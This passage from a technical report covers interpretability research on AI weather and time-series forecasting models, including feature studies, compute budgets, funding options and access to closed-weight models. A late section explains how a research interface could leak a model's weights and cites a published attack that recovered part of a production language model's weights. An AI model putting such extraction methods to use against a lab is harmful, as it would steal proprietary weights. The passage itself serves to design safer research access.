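Removing the excess convection weakened the storms by a median of 2.5 hPa (the usual unit of air pressure), and removing the excess vorticity weakened them by 3.0 hPa. Removing features that are active equally often across the globe changed the storms' strength by less than 0.1 hPa. This control is less convincing than it looks, because inside the storms those features were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so there was very little to remove.

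Amplifying the convection feature cut the error in central pressure by a median of 51%, but only when Gu and Last picked the best value of $s$ for each storm after seeing the result. A forecaster would have to choose it beforehand. When they chose the setting for each storm from the other six, the gain from convection disappeared, while the vorticity feature kept its gain:

| Forecast | Median error, best setting for each storm (hPa) | Median error, setting chosen from other storms (hPa) |
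|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GraphCast | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Convection feature amplified | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Vorticity feature amplified | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Simple bias correction | – | 2.3 |

The bias correction adjusts each storm's forecast by the average amount by which GraphCast underestimated the other six storms. It requires no access to the model's internals, yet it did better than changing the convection feature for all seven storms and better than changing the vorticity feature for four of them. The comparison slightly favors the bias correction, since Gu and Last fitted it only to storms that strengthened rapidly. It also corrects only the pressure, while changing a feature alters the whole storm as the forecast develops. All these errors are measured against ERA5, whose pressures for these storms were more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements, so even a forecast that matched ERA5 exactly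 would show the storms as much too weak.

The label "convection" describes where a feature is active, but it doesn't establish that GraphCast uses the feature to compute convection. The label was also a poor guide to the effect of changing the feature. When Gu and Last amplified the feature by a factor of 2.5, the error for Ida fell by 71%, but the error for Typhoon Haiyan quadrupled. Researchers should treat a label as a hypothesis about a feature's role and test it on cases they didn't use to choose the feature or the settings.

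Features also vary between SAEs trained on the same layer. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs on each of GraphCast's 16 layers, changing only the random numbers at the start of training. At layer 8, the best cyclone feature's $F_1$ score, calculated slightly differently, ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. The best feature scored far higher than the second best in one SAE, but almost the same in another. A group that trained a single SAE could therefore conclude that GraphCast has one dedicated cyclone feature or several, depending on the random numbers it used.

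The broader pattern was more stable across the SAEs. In each one, several features carried information about a cyclone's position, and some of these also reflected the shape of its pressure field. Liu and colleagues argue that this shared pattern is a better target for interpretation than any individual feature. They didn't change any features, so they can't say whether GraphCast uses the information.

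The design of the SAE matters too. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) used a small weather model called SONNY to compare an ordinary SAE with one that learns a separate response curve for each feature. Both found a feature within three degrees of Typhoon Mangkhut. Only the new design found one centred on the European heatwave of June 2019. That feature overlapped with a blocking high, the phenomenon MacMillan and Ouellette had failed to find. The ordinary SAE's closest match was over the Middle East. This is a single event, but it suggests that a search can fail because of the SAE's design as well as because of the model.

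### Watching a forecast take shape

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) shows what is present at one layer of a model. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues at LMU Munich wanted to follow the forecast through every layer. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026), they took activations from partway through a model and passed them to its decoder, which normally receives only the final activations. This shows, for example, what GraphCast would forecast if it stopped after four layers.

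The decoder can't read early activations directly, because the same information can sit in different combinations of numbers at different layers. For each layer $i$, the team trained a translator:

$$X_{\text{final}} \approx W_i X_i + b_i$$

where $X_i$ stands for the activations after that layer, and the same $W_i$ and $b_i$ apply everywhere on Earth. The translators learned from a year of activations. Beylich and colleagues did this for GraphCast, for Microsoft's much larger Aurora and for ArchesWeather, a model that took roughly a hundredth of the computing to train.

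The three models built their forecasts in similar ways. Almost every layer reduced the error. Early layers made broad changes to the pressure pattern, and later ones added finer detail, such as along fronts. Large-scale winds were consistent with the pressure from the beginning, while smaller-scale winds became more consistent layer by layer.

Surprisingly, much of GraphCast's forecast existed before its main processing layers ran, when mesh points hadn't yet exchanged any information. For most variables, decoding the initial activations gave 30–70% of the error that would come from assuming that the weather stayed the same. Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoder and decoder do a substantial part of the forecasting. However, they had trained the translator to predict the final activations from the initial ones, so some of the skill may come from the translator and not from GraphCast.

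Liu and colleagues found a similar progression for individual storms. At each layer, they took the feature that best matched a cyclone's current position and compared it with the cyclone's position six hours later. The better match changed in the middle of the network. Up to layer 7, the feature matched the current position at least as well as the later one, but from layer 8 onwards it matched the later position better.

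The Munich group has also released software for browsing GraphCast's activations, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*. A user selects a region, and the tool finds the combination of activations that varies most within it. Around a low-pressure trough over North America, this combination had opposite signs on either side of the trough. The same pattern appeared along other troughs and moved east with them the next day. Over the Sahel, the combination the tool found correlated with humidity. These are correlations from a few dates, useful mainly for deciding what to test next.

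### An air-pollution model built on weather

Microsoft fine-tuned a version of Aurora, a general model of weather and climate, to forecast air pollution. Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) studied both the forecasts and the activations of this version in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, so readers can compare what each kind of evidence contributed.

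For their first experiments, the researchers only needed to choose Aurora's inputs. When they added five parts per billion of nitrogen oxides everywhere, the model predicted that surface ozone would fall in 89% of places within 12 hours, as chemists would expect in polluted air. But in some places it predicted less than zero ozone. It also handled wildfire smoke badly. During fires in north-western Spain in July 2022, a physics-based forecast showed a plume of carbon monoxide moving north for two days, but in Aurora's forecast the plume had largely smoothed out after one day.

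Hu and colleagues trained an SAE on each of Aurora's 48 processing blocks to look for the causes. They also extracted the main patterns of variation in the activations. These patterns mostly followed weather and geography, including the outlines of the Andes and the Tibetan Plateau, and little was specific to chemistry. One feature was active almost entirely along a single line of latitude, much like the mesh-locked features in GraphCast.

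They then removed ten features, one at a time. Removing the most influential one changed surface ozone by an average of 0.84 parts per billion and nitrogen dioxide by as much as 57 parts per billion in a single place. Each removal they studied in detail affected several pollutants together, in patterns that didn't match any one chemical process. They had chosen features that made up an especially large share of the activations somewhere on the map, so removing one could disturb a forecast regardless of what it represented. A comparison with equally large random changes would help to rule this out.

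Hu and colleagues argue that Aurora's reliance on weather patterns contributes to its problems with smoke. That is plausible, but they didn't show that changing those patterns would preserve a plume. They also mention a simpler explanation, which is that the model receives no information during a forecast that the fire is still burning. The clearest evidence of faulty chemistry came from the forecasts, while studying the model's internals mainly produced ideas about the cause.

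### Time series and world events

Far fewer studies have examined models that forecast other kinds of data. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained SAEs at six points in Chronos-T5-Large, an Amazon model with 710 million weights that forecasts series of numbers such as sales or electricity demand. Chronos sorts values into 4,096 bins and predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. Mishra removed 392 features one at a time. Each removal worsened a standard error score for probability forecasts, which Mishra takes as proof that all 392 matter.

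Part of that result probably comes from the method. As Mishra describes the procedure, it replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction and, unlike MacMillan and Ouellette's, did not add back the reconstruction error. The forecast could therefore get worse even if the removed feature did nothing. In the largest test, on the encoder's last layer, removing any one of 200 features raised the error by nearly the same amount, 2.37 on average and never more than 2.44. Removing them cumulatively left the error flat, at about 3.6. If the individual features had caused the damage, removing 200 should have done much more harm than removing one.

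The results for the middle of the encoder are more persuasive. Removing 64 features there raised the error from 2.61 to 25.32. Many features in this layer responded to sudden jumps in test series that Mishra had generated, and very few responded to seasonal cycles. The last layer had far more features with recognisable meanings, but removing 64 of them slightly improved the forecasts. As in GraphCast, features that were easy to label weren't necessarily important. Across all six points, 83% of features had no label, and the removal tests used only one collection of datasets.

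Little comparable work exists. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) cites only Mishra in its review of SAE research on large, general-purpose time-series models. Other researchers have used different methods. *Less is More* (2025) reports that 20–60% of the channels in one type of layer in Chronos and Time-MoE models stayed inactive on the data it tested. This finding is useful for making the models smaller but explains little about how they forecast. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) examines how such models encode concepts at different depths. It also lists TimeGPT, but outsiders can't repeat this kind of analysis on that model because they can use it only through its owner's interface. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) questions the assumption that motivates SAEs, which is that forecasting networks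 need to pack many overlapping concepts into the same activations.

Studies of activations are even harder to find for language models that forecast elections, share prices and other events. Researchers usually study the models' answers instead. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), for example, asks for the probability that a share's return will fall in a certain range and, separately, for the probability that it won't. If the two don't add up to 100%, the forecasts are inconsistent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) asks models for probabilities of real events along with a short rationale, but the rationale is also an output and may not reflect how the model arrived at its probability. Closed weights aren't the only reason for the shortage of such studies, since open-weight language models would allow the kind of experiment that MacMillan and Ouellette ran on GraphCast.

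### What forecasts alone could have shown

| Study | Result that required internal access | What forecasts or chosen inputs could show |
|---|---|---|
| MacMillan and Ouellette | A cyclone feature whose strength affects the forecast storm | Whether GraphCast's ordinary storms are physically balanced |
| Gu and Last | A mesh-locked feature that global accuracy depends on | That GraphCast underestimates storms, and by how much to correct it |
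| Liu and colleagues | Cyclone information spread over several features, shifting towards the future in later layers | How accurately GraphCast forecasts a cyclone's position |
| Cheon | Typhoon and heatwave features in SONNY | How well SONNY forecasts those events |
| Beylich and colleagues | Forecasts that develop from coarse to fine across layers | The balance and sharpness of the finished forecast |
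| Hu and colleagues | Activations organised mainly around weather | Negative ozone and disappearing smoke |
| Mishra | A middle layer that forecasts depend on heavily | How well Chronos handles jumps and seasonal cycles |

The middle column mostly covers how a model produces a forecast, and the right-hand column how good the forecast is. So far, studies of models' internals have been better at explaining known weaknesses than at finding new ones. One exception is the dependence on mesh-locked features, which ordinary accuracy scores would not reveal.

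Well-designed tests can also reveal more than accuracy scores do, even without access to a model's internals. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes an experiment on FourCastNet, Aurora, Prithvi WxC and GraphCast. Partway through a 60-day forecast, the researchers supplied perfect values for one variable, such as temperature, and checked whether the model's other variables improved, as they would in the real atmosphere. This test doesn't require reading the model's activations. The results differed greatly between models, and two of the four spread the correction sensibly, even in the tropics.

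### Whether findings carry over to a newer model

Because of those differences, what researchers learn from an older, open model may not hold for a closed one. An SAE can't be moved from one to the other because it fits the activations of one layer under one set of weights, so feature 3243 would mean nothing in another model. The design may also change. MacMillan and Ouellette note that later models in GraphCast's line use attention, which lets a network weight some incoming messages more heavily than others, while GraphCast adds them up.

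General findings are more likely to carry over to other models. Beylich and colleagues saw the same progression from coarse to fine in three models with very different designs, and in three versions of GraphCast, though they checked two of those versions less thoroughly. They attribute the differences between models mostly to specific design choices, such as where a network changes its internal resolution. Researchers have also found cyclone features in both GraphCast and SONNY. A new weather model from Google would probably represent cyclones internally too, but it might use that representation differently.

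How similar a successor is internally to the original model also depends on how the company made it. Aurora's activations still mostly followed the weather after fine-tuning for air pollution, which suggests that a fine-tuned model keeps much of its predecessor's internal organisation. Hu and colleagues haven't yet traced individual features from the original model to the fine-tuned one. If the company trains the successor from scratch, any similarity has to come from learning the same task on similar data.

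Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a finding from an open forecasting model holds in its closed successor. Now that the weights of WeatherNext 2 are public, researchers could at least test whether findings from GraphCast hold in a newer Google model. They could also compare the four networks in WeatherNext 2 to see which findings vary when the design stays the same. If the dependence on mesh-locked features appeared in GraphCast and in all four networks, it would be reasonable to look for it in WeatherNext 3. If it appeared in only one or two of the networks, there would be little basis for expecting it in WeatherNext 3.

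## Estimating the computing, storage and staff time

In the budget below, a study of GraphCast's activations takes about 200 hours on a single chip, less than a hundredth of the computing used to train the model. Storage is a bigger problem, because a group that saved all the activations would need hundreds of terabytes. Staff time is the hardest to estimate, because researchers rarely report it.

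### Forty years of activations

The budget follows MacMillan and Ouellette's SAE study, *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. Four forecasts a day for 40 years make about 58,440, each with a list of 512 numbers at every one of the 40,962 mesh points, so a single layer yields

$$58{,}440 \times 40{,}962 \approx 2.39\ \text{billion lists}$$

At two bytes per number, each list takes up 1,024 bytes. The lists for one layer need 2.45 terabytes (TB) of storage, and those for all 16 layers need 39 TB.

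GraphCast also holds 512 numbers for each of the 327,660 connections between mesh points. There are eight times as many connections as points, so saving both raises the total to 22 TB for one layer and 353 TB for all 16. MacMillan and Ouellette left the connections out, partly because of the storage required. The omission could matter for the science, because information passes from layer to layer through the connections as well as the points.

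There are several ways to save less:

| What the group keeps | One layer | All 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh points and connections, 40 years | 22 TB | 353 TB |
| Mesh points, 40 years | 2.45 TB | 39 TB |
| Mesh points, 20 years | 1.2 TB | 20 TB |
| 32 active features per mesh point, 40 years | 0.31 TB | 4.9 TB |
| Random tenth of the mesh points, 40 years | 0.25 TB | 3.9 TB |

Twenty years was the smallest amount of data with which the SAE's error levelled off in the Stanford study. But MacMillan and Ouellette used each list only once, so the 20-year requirement may partly reflect how many training steps an SAE needs. A group might need fewer years if it trained on the same lists several times or changed the learning rate, but the study didn't test either.

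Random sampling keeps the full range of seasons and years but leaves fewer examples of rare events. Cyclones cover about one mesh point in 10,000, so 40 years of data contain roughly 240,000 cyclone points, and a random tenth contains about 24,000. That is probably enough to train on, but mapping a feature during a particular storm requires every mesh point, which the group can get by rerunning GraphCast for those dates.

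Once the SAE is trained, a group can save storage by keeping only the active features. Each mesh point has 32 of them, and each takes two bytes for its strength and two to record which of the 4,096 features it is. That comes to 128 bytes per mesh point, an eighth of the original size. This discards the SAE's reconstruction error, which an intervention has to add back, but rerunning the model recovers it.

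### Chip time

*Running the model.* GraphCast's one-minute forecasts run on a Google TPU v4 chip, according to Spheron, which rents out GPUs. At that speed, each six-hour step takes at most 1.5 seconds, so 58,440 steps take about 24 hours.

Moving the data may well take longer than the calculation. Every step needs a new weather state of 236 million values, almost a gigabyte at four bytes each, so the disks have to deliver more than 600 megabytes a second to keep the chip busy. Uncompressed, 40 years of input come to 55 TB, more than the activations from all 16 layers. A group can avoid storing it all by downloading, processing and deleting one month at a time, but downloading all 40 years would still take five days on a one-gigabit connection running at full speed.

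*Training the SAEs.* A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{training examples}$$

Reconstructing a list takes one multiplication and one addition per SAE weight, and computing the corrections during training takes about four more operations per weight. An SAE with 4,096 features has 4.2 million weights, so training on 2.39 billion lists takes about $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations. At a sustained 10 trillion operations a second, a cautious figure for a modern GPU, this takes 1.7 hours.

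Groups usually need to train more than one SAE. Training all 20 combinations of sparsity and dictionary size that MacMillan and Ouellette explored would take about 63 hours on the full data, because larger dictionaries take longer to train. Liu and colleagues found that the features also depend on the random seed, so it makes sense to train the final version with five different seeds.

A group can repeat a small set of forecasts with interventions in minutes. At the speed above, the seven ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida in the Stanford study would take under seven minutes. Gu and Last ran 84 four-day forecasts, covering seven storms with each of two features set to six strengths, which would take about half an hour. A systematic search would take far longer, because removing each of the 4,096 features in turn from six two-day forecasts requires almost 200,000 steps.

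| Cost | What it covers | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 40 years with the trained weights, then again with random weights as a control | 49 |
| Training SAEs | 20 settings, four repeats of the best one, and one SAE for the control | 71 |
| Interventions | Removing every feature in turn from six two-day forecasts | 82 |
| Total | | 202 |

These figures are ideal, and they use the model's speed on Google's own hardware. Allowing four times as long for slower chips, bugs and abandoned ideas gives about 800 hours. The control with random weights needs another 2.45 TB of storage, unless the group deletes the first set of activations before starting on the second.

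Reusing other people's work greatly reduces the resources a project needs. Gu and Last used the Stanford SAE, so they did not have to train their own, and their 12 years of activations from layer 8 take up about 0.7 TB at two bytes per number.

### Hardware for newer and larger models

WeatherNext 2 needs a chip with much more memory than its 183.8 million weights occupy. The weights take up less than a gigabyte, but a single forecast at full resolution needs about 50 GB, according to the notes with a third party's version of Google's weights on Hugging Face. Most of that space holds the values on the grid and the mesh. One six-hour step took 96 seconds on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough for a quick test, but 40 years of steps would take 65 days.

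The model holds 768 numbers at each mesh point and has 24 layers, so the same 40 years would take up 3.7 TB for one layer and 88 TB for all of them. A group comparing the model's four networks in full would need four times as much storage, and more if it recorded several random draws from each.

For hosted runs, Google requires A100 or H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory, one for each alternative forecast in the ensemble. A 64-member ensemble therefore needs a quota of 64 GPUs. If the quota is too small, some jobs can fail while others run, leaving the ensemble incomplete. Google also offers a cheaper tier, but it can take those machines back when it needs them elsewhere.

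A beginner would do better with the small version. Hugging Face's *WeatherNext 2 Mini*, which is also a page for a third party's conversion, describes a model with 56.7 million weights and 10,242 mesh points that fits on a P100, a GPU from 2016, or even on an ordinary processor. Storing one layer's activations for forty years of weather would take 0.6 TB. The page lists 24 layers in one place and 16 in another, but 16 fits the total number of weights much better. There are also two copies trained on data up to 2022 and 2023, so a group can test its findings on weather from after the training period. The small model forecasts less accurately, and a feature found in it may not exist in the large one.

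Language models need more memory because they have so many weights. A group studying how an open model with 70 billion weights forecasts world events would need at least two 80 GB GPUs, since the weights alone take up 140 GB at two bytes each. Models of this size typically have 80 layers and hold 8,192 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer. If the group asks 10,000 questions and each involves 5,000 tokens of news articles and reasoning, the activations fill 0.8 TB for one layer and 66 TB for all 80, which is close to the storage for a weather model. An SAE with the same ratio of features to activations as GraphCast's would have over a billion weights and take about nine hours to train on one layer.

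Beyond 70 billion weights, the engineering gets much harder. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) estimate that a model with 530 billion weights needs about 1 TB of memory, or at least 13 large GPUs spread over several machines. They also reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although far better open models were available. As a remedy, they propose a shared service, NDIF, which keeps a large open model loaded and runs experiments for many researchers at once. Groups using it write code to read or change activations but don't have to host the model.

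### Staff time

Neither GraphCast feature study reports how many hours its authors worked. The best evidence on preparation comes from NSF Unidata, a US centre that provides atmospheric scientists with data and software. Its staff set out to run two open weather models, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, on a cloud system for researchers. GPUs with less than 10 GB of memory were too small, and some models reached the limit of even a 20 GB GPU.

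Much of the trouble was with software, because the models depended on particular combinations of hardware, drivers and Python packages. The staff expected their own instructions to go out of date quickly. Researchers also have to obtain credentials for ECMWF's data services and learn specialised file formats. One popular package for running AI weather models needs direct access to an ECMWF archive that is usually open only to member states and licensed institutions. A group could spend weeks on these problems before recording any activations.

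Converted models can save some of that time, but they need checking. The converted full-size WeatherNext 2 on Hugging Face works with PyTorch, the framework that tools such as NNsight are built for. The developer of the conversion ran a complete forecast only with the closely related cyclone model, because the public sample data lacks a wind variable that WeatherNext 2 requires. A careful group would compare the converted model's forecasts with those from Google's original code before interpreting the model.

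A rough plan might give one full-time researcher three months to get the model, data and recording code working and another six to nine months for the SAEs, interventions and controls, with regular help from an atmospheric scientist. These figures are guesses, and a group that reuses a published SAE could finish much sooner. Even then, the work would take months, though it would use only days of chip time.

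### Where the computing comes from

Both feature studies relied at least partly on academic computing. MacMillan and Ouellette used Stanford's Sherlock cluster and resources from the university's Doerr School of Sustainability. MacMillan had fellowships from Stanford and the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Gu and Last had a Compound Reverie Grant and got their computing from World Mechanics and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada. They declared no competing interests. Neither paper lists Google among its supporters.

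A university's own cluster is often the quickest option, but many universities have little computing capacity to offer. NSF described access to AI infrastructure in the United States as "highly uneven" in August 2026, when it announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs. The hubs won't help a project that starts soon. According to Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026), proposals weren't due until 4 November, and NSF's money will pay for coordination and training, while the hubs' partners have to secure the hardware.

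Several US programmes could cover an 800-hour project. The National Center for Atmospheric Research offers small awards aimed at people early in their careers (NSF NCAR, *University allocations*). ACCESS, which allocates time on academic supercomputers, has four tiers, and the paperwork ranges from an abstract for the smallest to ten pages for the largest (NJEdge, 2026). In one round of the largest tier, ACCESS awarded more than 4 million GPU-hours to 90 projects, and the average project received 90% of what it had requested.

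The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is still a pilot, but it has supported more than 800 projects since January 2024, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. The research must involve AI, and every user, including the lead researcher, must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States (NAIRR Pilot, 2025). A co-author therefore couldn't run experiments on it from a university abroad. NAIRR Pilot reviews full proposals, which are under three pages, about once a month. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) says that a request submitted by the 15th normally gets a decision by the end of the following month. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a guide from the University of California, Riverside, also describes short start-up projects for testing code.

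| Programme | Size of award | Applicants or paperwork | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCAR exploratory | Up to 1,500 GPU-hours | Students, postdocs and new faculty at US universities, without a sponsored project | A few days |
| ACCESS, smaller tiers | Varies by tier | Abstract to three pages | Usually under 24 hours |
| ACCESS, top tier | Over 44,000 GPU-hours on average | Ten pages | About two months from the deadline |
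| NAIRR start-up | Up to three months of use | US-based users | About two weeks |
| NAIRR research | No fixed limit | US-based users, under three pages | Six to eleven weeks |

Retraining a model takes far more computing. GraphCast's original training took about 21,500 chip-hours, 14 times the largest NCAR exploratory award. A group could try the top tier of ACCESS or NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley. NERSC's 2026 call for AI projects, which closed in April, offered up to 10,000 hours on machines with four GPUs each, according to the grant-search company Granted AI.

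Canadian faculty can apply to the Digital Research Alliance, which gives modest computing access by default and allocates larger amounts through a yearly competition. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, runs separate calls for small development projects and large research projects. A team spread over several countries may be better off applying in the country where the person running the experiments works.

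Groups may also be able to get credits from companies, but credits for renting GPUs are more useful than credits for a model's interface. The Riverside guide mentions NAIRR credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces, which buy a model's answers but not access to its activations. In October 2026, Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, citing Politico, reported that the start-up National Compute planned to donate $100 million of computing to US science. The credits were for researchers in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, so other groups can't count on them. Credits can also run out halfway through a project and leave a group dependent on the donor for more.

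### What small budgets leave out

Both feature studies concentrated on layer 8, so they couldn't follow a feature through the network. Covering all 16 layers would have taken 16 times as much storage and, for groups training SAEs, 16 times as much training. Liu and colleagues covered every layer and found a shift in cyclone features in the middle of the network, where the other studies had taken their only sample.

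The number of storms is also small. Besides their seven main cyclones, Gu and Last doubled a group of three convection features in five Southern Hemisphere storms. The error fell by 70% for Cyclone Marcus but by only 5% for Harold, and rose by 9% for Winston. With results this uneven, five more storms could easily change the average. Gu and Last didn't report the same test for vorticity.

A missing control may be more serious. Gu and Last pushed the activations in five random directions to check whether any change of the same size would have a similar effect, but they did this only for the convection features. The vorticity feature arguably needed the check more, because its benefit held up better. Running five random directions at five strengths for all seven storms would take 175 four-day forecasts, or about 70 minutes on the chip assumed above, so computing is unlikely to have been the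 obstacle. A more plausible obstacle is the staff time needed to write, run and analyse the extra experiments, which a group can protect by listing its controls in the original budget.

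## Studying a model whose weights are closed

Google hasn't released the weights of WeatherNext 3, so an award of computing time is little help with it. A group that wants to study a model like this has to send its experiment to the lab, get the lab's permission to use a copy, or use a similar model instead.

In their cyclone experiment, MacMillan and Ouellette had to run GraphCast to save its activations and to change the cyclone feature they found. Training the sparse autoencoder and searching it for that feature required only the saved activations and a public dataset.

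### Sending an experiment to a remote model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service for studying large open models. Researchers send it experiments through NNsight, a free Python package for reading and changing activations.

A researcher writes ordinary Python code inside a marked block. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, NNsight doesn't run this code straight away. It turns the code into an intervention graph, which records each operation and how the operations connect, and sends the graph to NDIF. A "getter" in the graph copies a value out of the model's computation, and a "setter" puts a new value back in. For the cyclone experiment, the main part of the graph would be short:

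$$v \;\xrightarrow{\text{getter}}\; v + \gamma\,\alpha_j\,w_j \;\xrightarrow{\text{setter}}\; \text{next layer}$$

The middle step strengthens or weakens the cyclone feature as MacMillan and Ouellette did, by adding a multiple of its direction $w_j$ to the activations $v$. The server runs the model up to the chosen layer, does the researcher's arithmetic, and continues with the new values. It returns only what the researcher marked for saving, which could be as little as the storm's central pressure. The graph can't contain loops, so a researcher can't use activations from layer 12 to change layer 8 in the same pass.

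In one demonstration, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B the words "The truth is the" and used three lines of code to set three of its activations to 10. The model's next word was "lie".

To stop users who share a model from interfering with each other, NDIF's server accepts only approved operations and blocks direct access to the weights. Researchers can still imitate a change to a weight by altering the values that the model computes from it. Anthropic's internal tool, Garçon, lets users run any code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. Petals sends activations to the researcher's computer to be changed and then back again. NDIF was much faster than Petals at such experiments because it changes the activations on the server. With a closed model, fewer activations would also leave the server.

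NDIF doesn't offer any closed models. As of 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the language models Llama-3.1-405B, gpt-oss-20B and GPT-J-6B, and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF's *Get Started* adds several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. All of these models have open weights, and none is a weather model. A group could use NDIF today to study how Llama 3.1 estimates the odds of an election result, but not how a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic does. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, access is free for education and research, but users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator.

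Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the absence of closed models a key limitation, but they think companies could technically support the system. The server code is public, so a lab could run its own version. According to PyPI's *nnsight* page, the current version of NNsight (0.8.4) works with any PyTorch model. Google wrote its weather models in JAX, a different framework, so it would have to adapt them first.

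### What Google's hosted service exposes

Google's custom runs of WeatherNext 2 also let outsiders use a model on remote machines, but with far less control. Users can choose the starting conditions, the length of the forecast, the number of alternative forecasts and whether to produce hourly output. Google's system then writes the finished forecasts to the user's storage and logs the job. The instructions describe no way to read activations, compute gradients or insert code into the model.

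The closest thing to an internal control is the "model seed", a setting from 1 to 4 that seems to select one of the model's four networks. A group could use it to see where the networks' forecasts of a storm differ, but not why. The terms in Google's *Accessing WeatherNext on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* also mention "authorised fine-tuning", but the instructions for running the model don't explain how to get it.

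Interpretability groups now have little reason to use this service, because Google has released the same model's weights without the hosted version's ban on reverse engineering. The main advantage of the hosted version is that Google supplies the GPUs.

Google offers forecasts from WeatherNext 3 but no custom runs of the model. Anyone with a Google account can apply for access to the forecasts, and Google typically approves requests within five to seven business days. The archive covers 2026, and Google is adding 2024 and 2025.

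### What a research interface could leak

Suppose Google built an interface like NDIF for WeatherNext 3. A careless design could give away the weights even if it blocked every attempt to read them directly. The basic operation in a neural network multiplies a list of numbers $x$ by a table of weights $W$ and adds a constant list $b$:

$$y = Wx + b$$

If a layer computes $y = Wx + b$, a researcher who sees both $x$ and $y$ for enough different examples can solve for $W$ and $b$. In GraphCast, the first layer in each mesh-point update takes in 1,024 numbers and produces 512. Recovering its weights takes 1,025 sufficiently different examples, and a single six-hour forecast supplies one example at each of 40,962 mesh points. Recovery is easier if the interface lets the researcher set $x$. An input of all zeros gives $b$, and an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives $b$ plus one column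 of $W$.

SAE research doesn't need this much detail, so the interface could return only the lists at the mesh points after each complete layer. In GraphCast, each layer produces these lists from the previous ones through four tables of weights, several non-linear steps and messages between points. A researcher who saw only the lists before and after a layer would find the weights much harder to work out, though perhaps not impossible.

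Even ordinary outputs can reveal part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used only OpenAI's normal interface to recover the final weight table of two of its language models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. A language model computes scores for tens of thousands of possible next tokens from a much shorter internal list of numbers, and patterns in those scores reveal the list's length. This method wouldn't reveal the length of GraphCast's internal list, because its final table turns 512 numbers into only 227. Still, the study gives labs a reason not to assume an interface is safe just because it returns only outputs.

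In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) suggests protecting closed models by limiting how much data users can download. Stealing a very large model would then take so long that the host would notice. At two bytes per weight, Llama-3.1-405B takes up 810 GB, so someone limited to 1 GB a day would need more than two years to copy it. But the four networks of WeatherNext 2 total only about 1.5 GB and could be copied in a day and a half.

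The cyclone experiment makes the problem worse because it needs so many activations. Forty years of activations from one layer of WeatherNext 2 take up 3.7 TB, roughly 2,500 times the size of the model. Any download limit low enough to protect the weights would also prevent researchers from downloading those activations.

The group could get round this by training the SAE on the lab's server, which is possible in principle because NNsight supports training loops. An SAE for WeatherNext 2 with 4,096 features would take up about 25 MB at four bytes per weight. The lab could allow 100 MB of downloads for the whole project. That would be enough for the SAE and a summary of the results, but for no more than 7% of the model's weights. The lab would still need to check what the group downloaded.

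### Moving the code, the weights or the researchers

A lab that doesn't want to build an interface could run the academics' code itself. The academics would send a program, and lab staff would inspect it, run it with the model's weights and return the results. Any method that works with open weights would work here, including gradients and fine-tuning. But the code could copy the weights into its output, deliberately or by mistake, so someone has to review both the program and its output.

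That review slows the work. If a group needed 30 rounds of corrections and each took a week, it would wait seven months. Researchers can avoid much of this delay by getting everything to work on WeatherNext 2 first. NDIF similarly encourages researchers to develop code on a small local model before running it on a large remote one. Some code would still break on WeatherNext 3, which has different inputs and outputs.

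A secure enclave is designed to keep the lab from seeing exactly what the group is looking for, or seeing the results first. It is a protected part of a computer, with memory that the computer's owner can't read. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. The lab checks the fingerprint and then sends the key that unlocks its encrypted weights. The academics do the same for their data and code. The enclave runs the experiment and releases only the outputs both sides have agreed to.

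However, an enclave can't check whether an output is safe to release, and if the academics' code is secret, the lab can't inspect it for attempts to copy the weights. A sensible compromise would be to run something like NDIF inside the enclave, so that the lab would know which operations were approved but not which ones the group used. Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and attackers have broken into earlier kinds of enclave. Hardware is less of an obstacle, since Nvidia's H100, one of the GPUs Google accepts for WeatherNext 2, supports this kind of confidential computing.

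Enclaves are more useful to evaluators with secret test questions than to weather researchers. The weather data and cyclone labels in the Stanford experiment are public, so using an enclave would take the academics a lot of work and mainly hide their choice of experiments.

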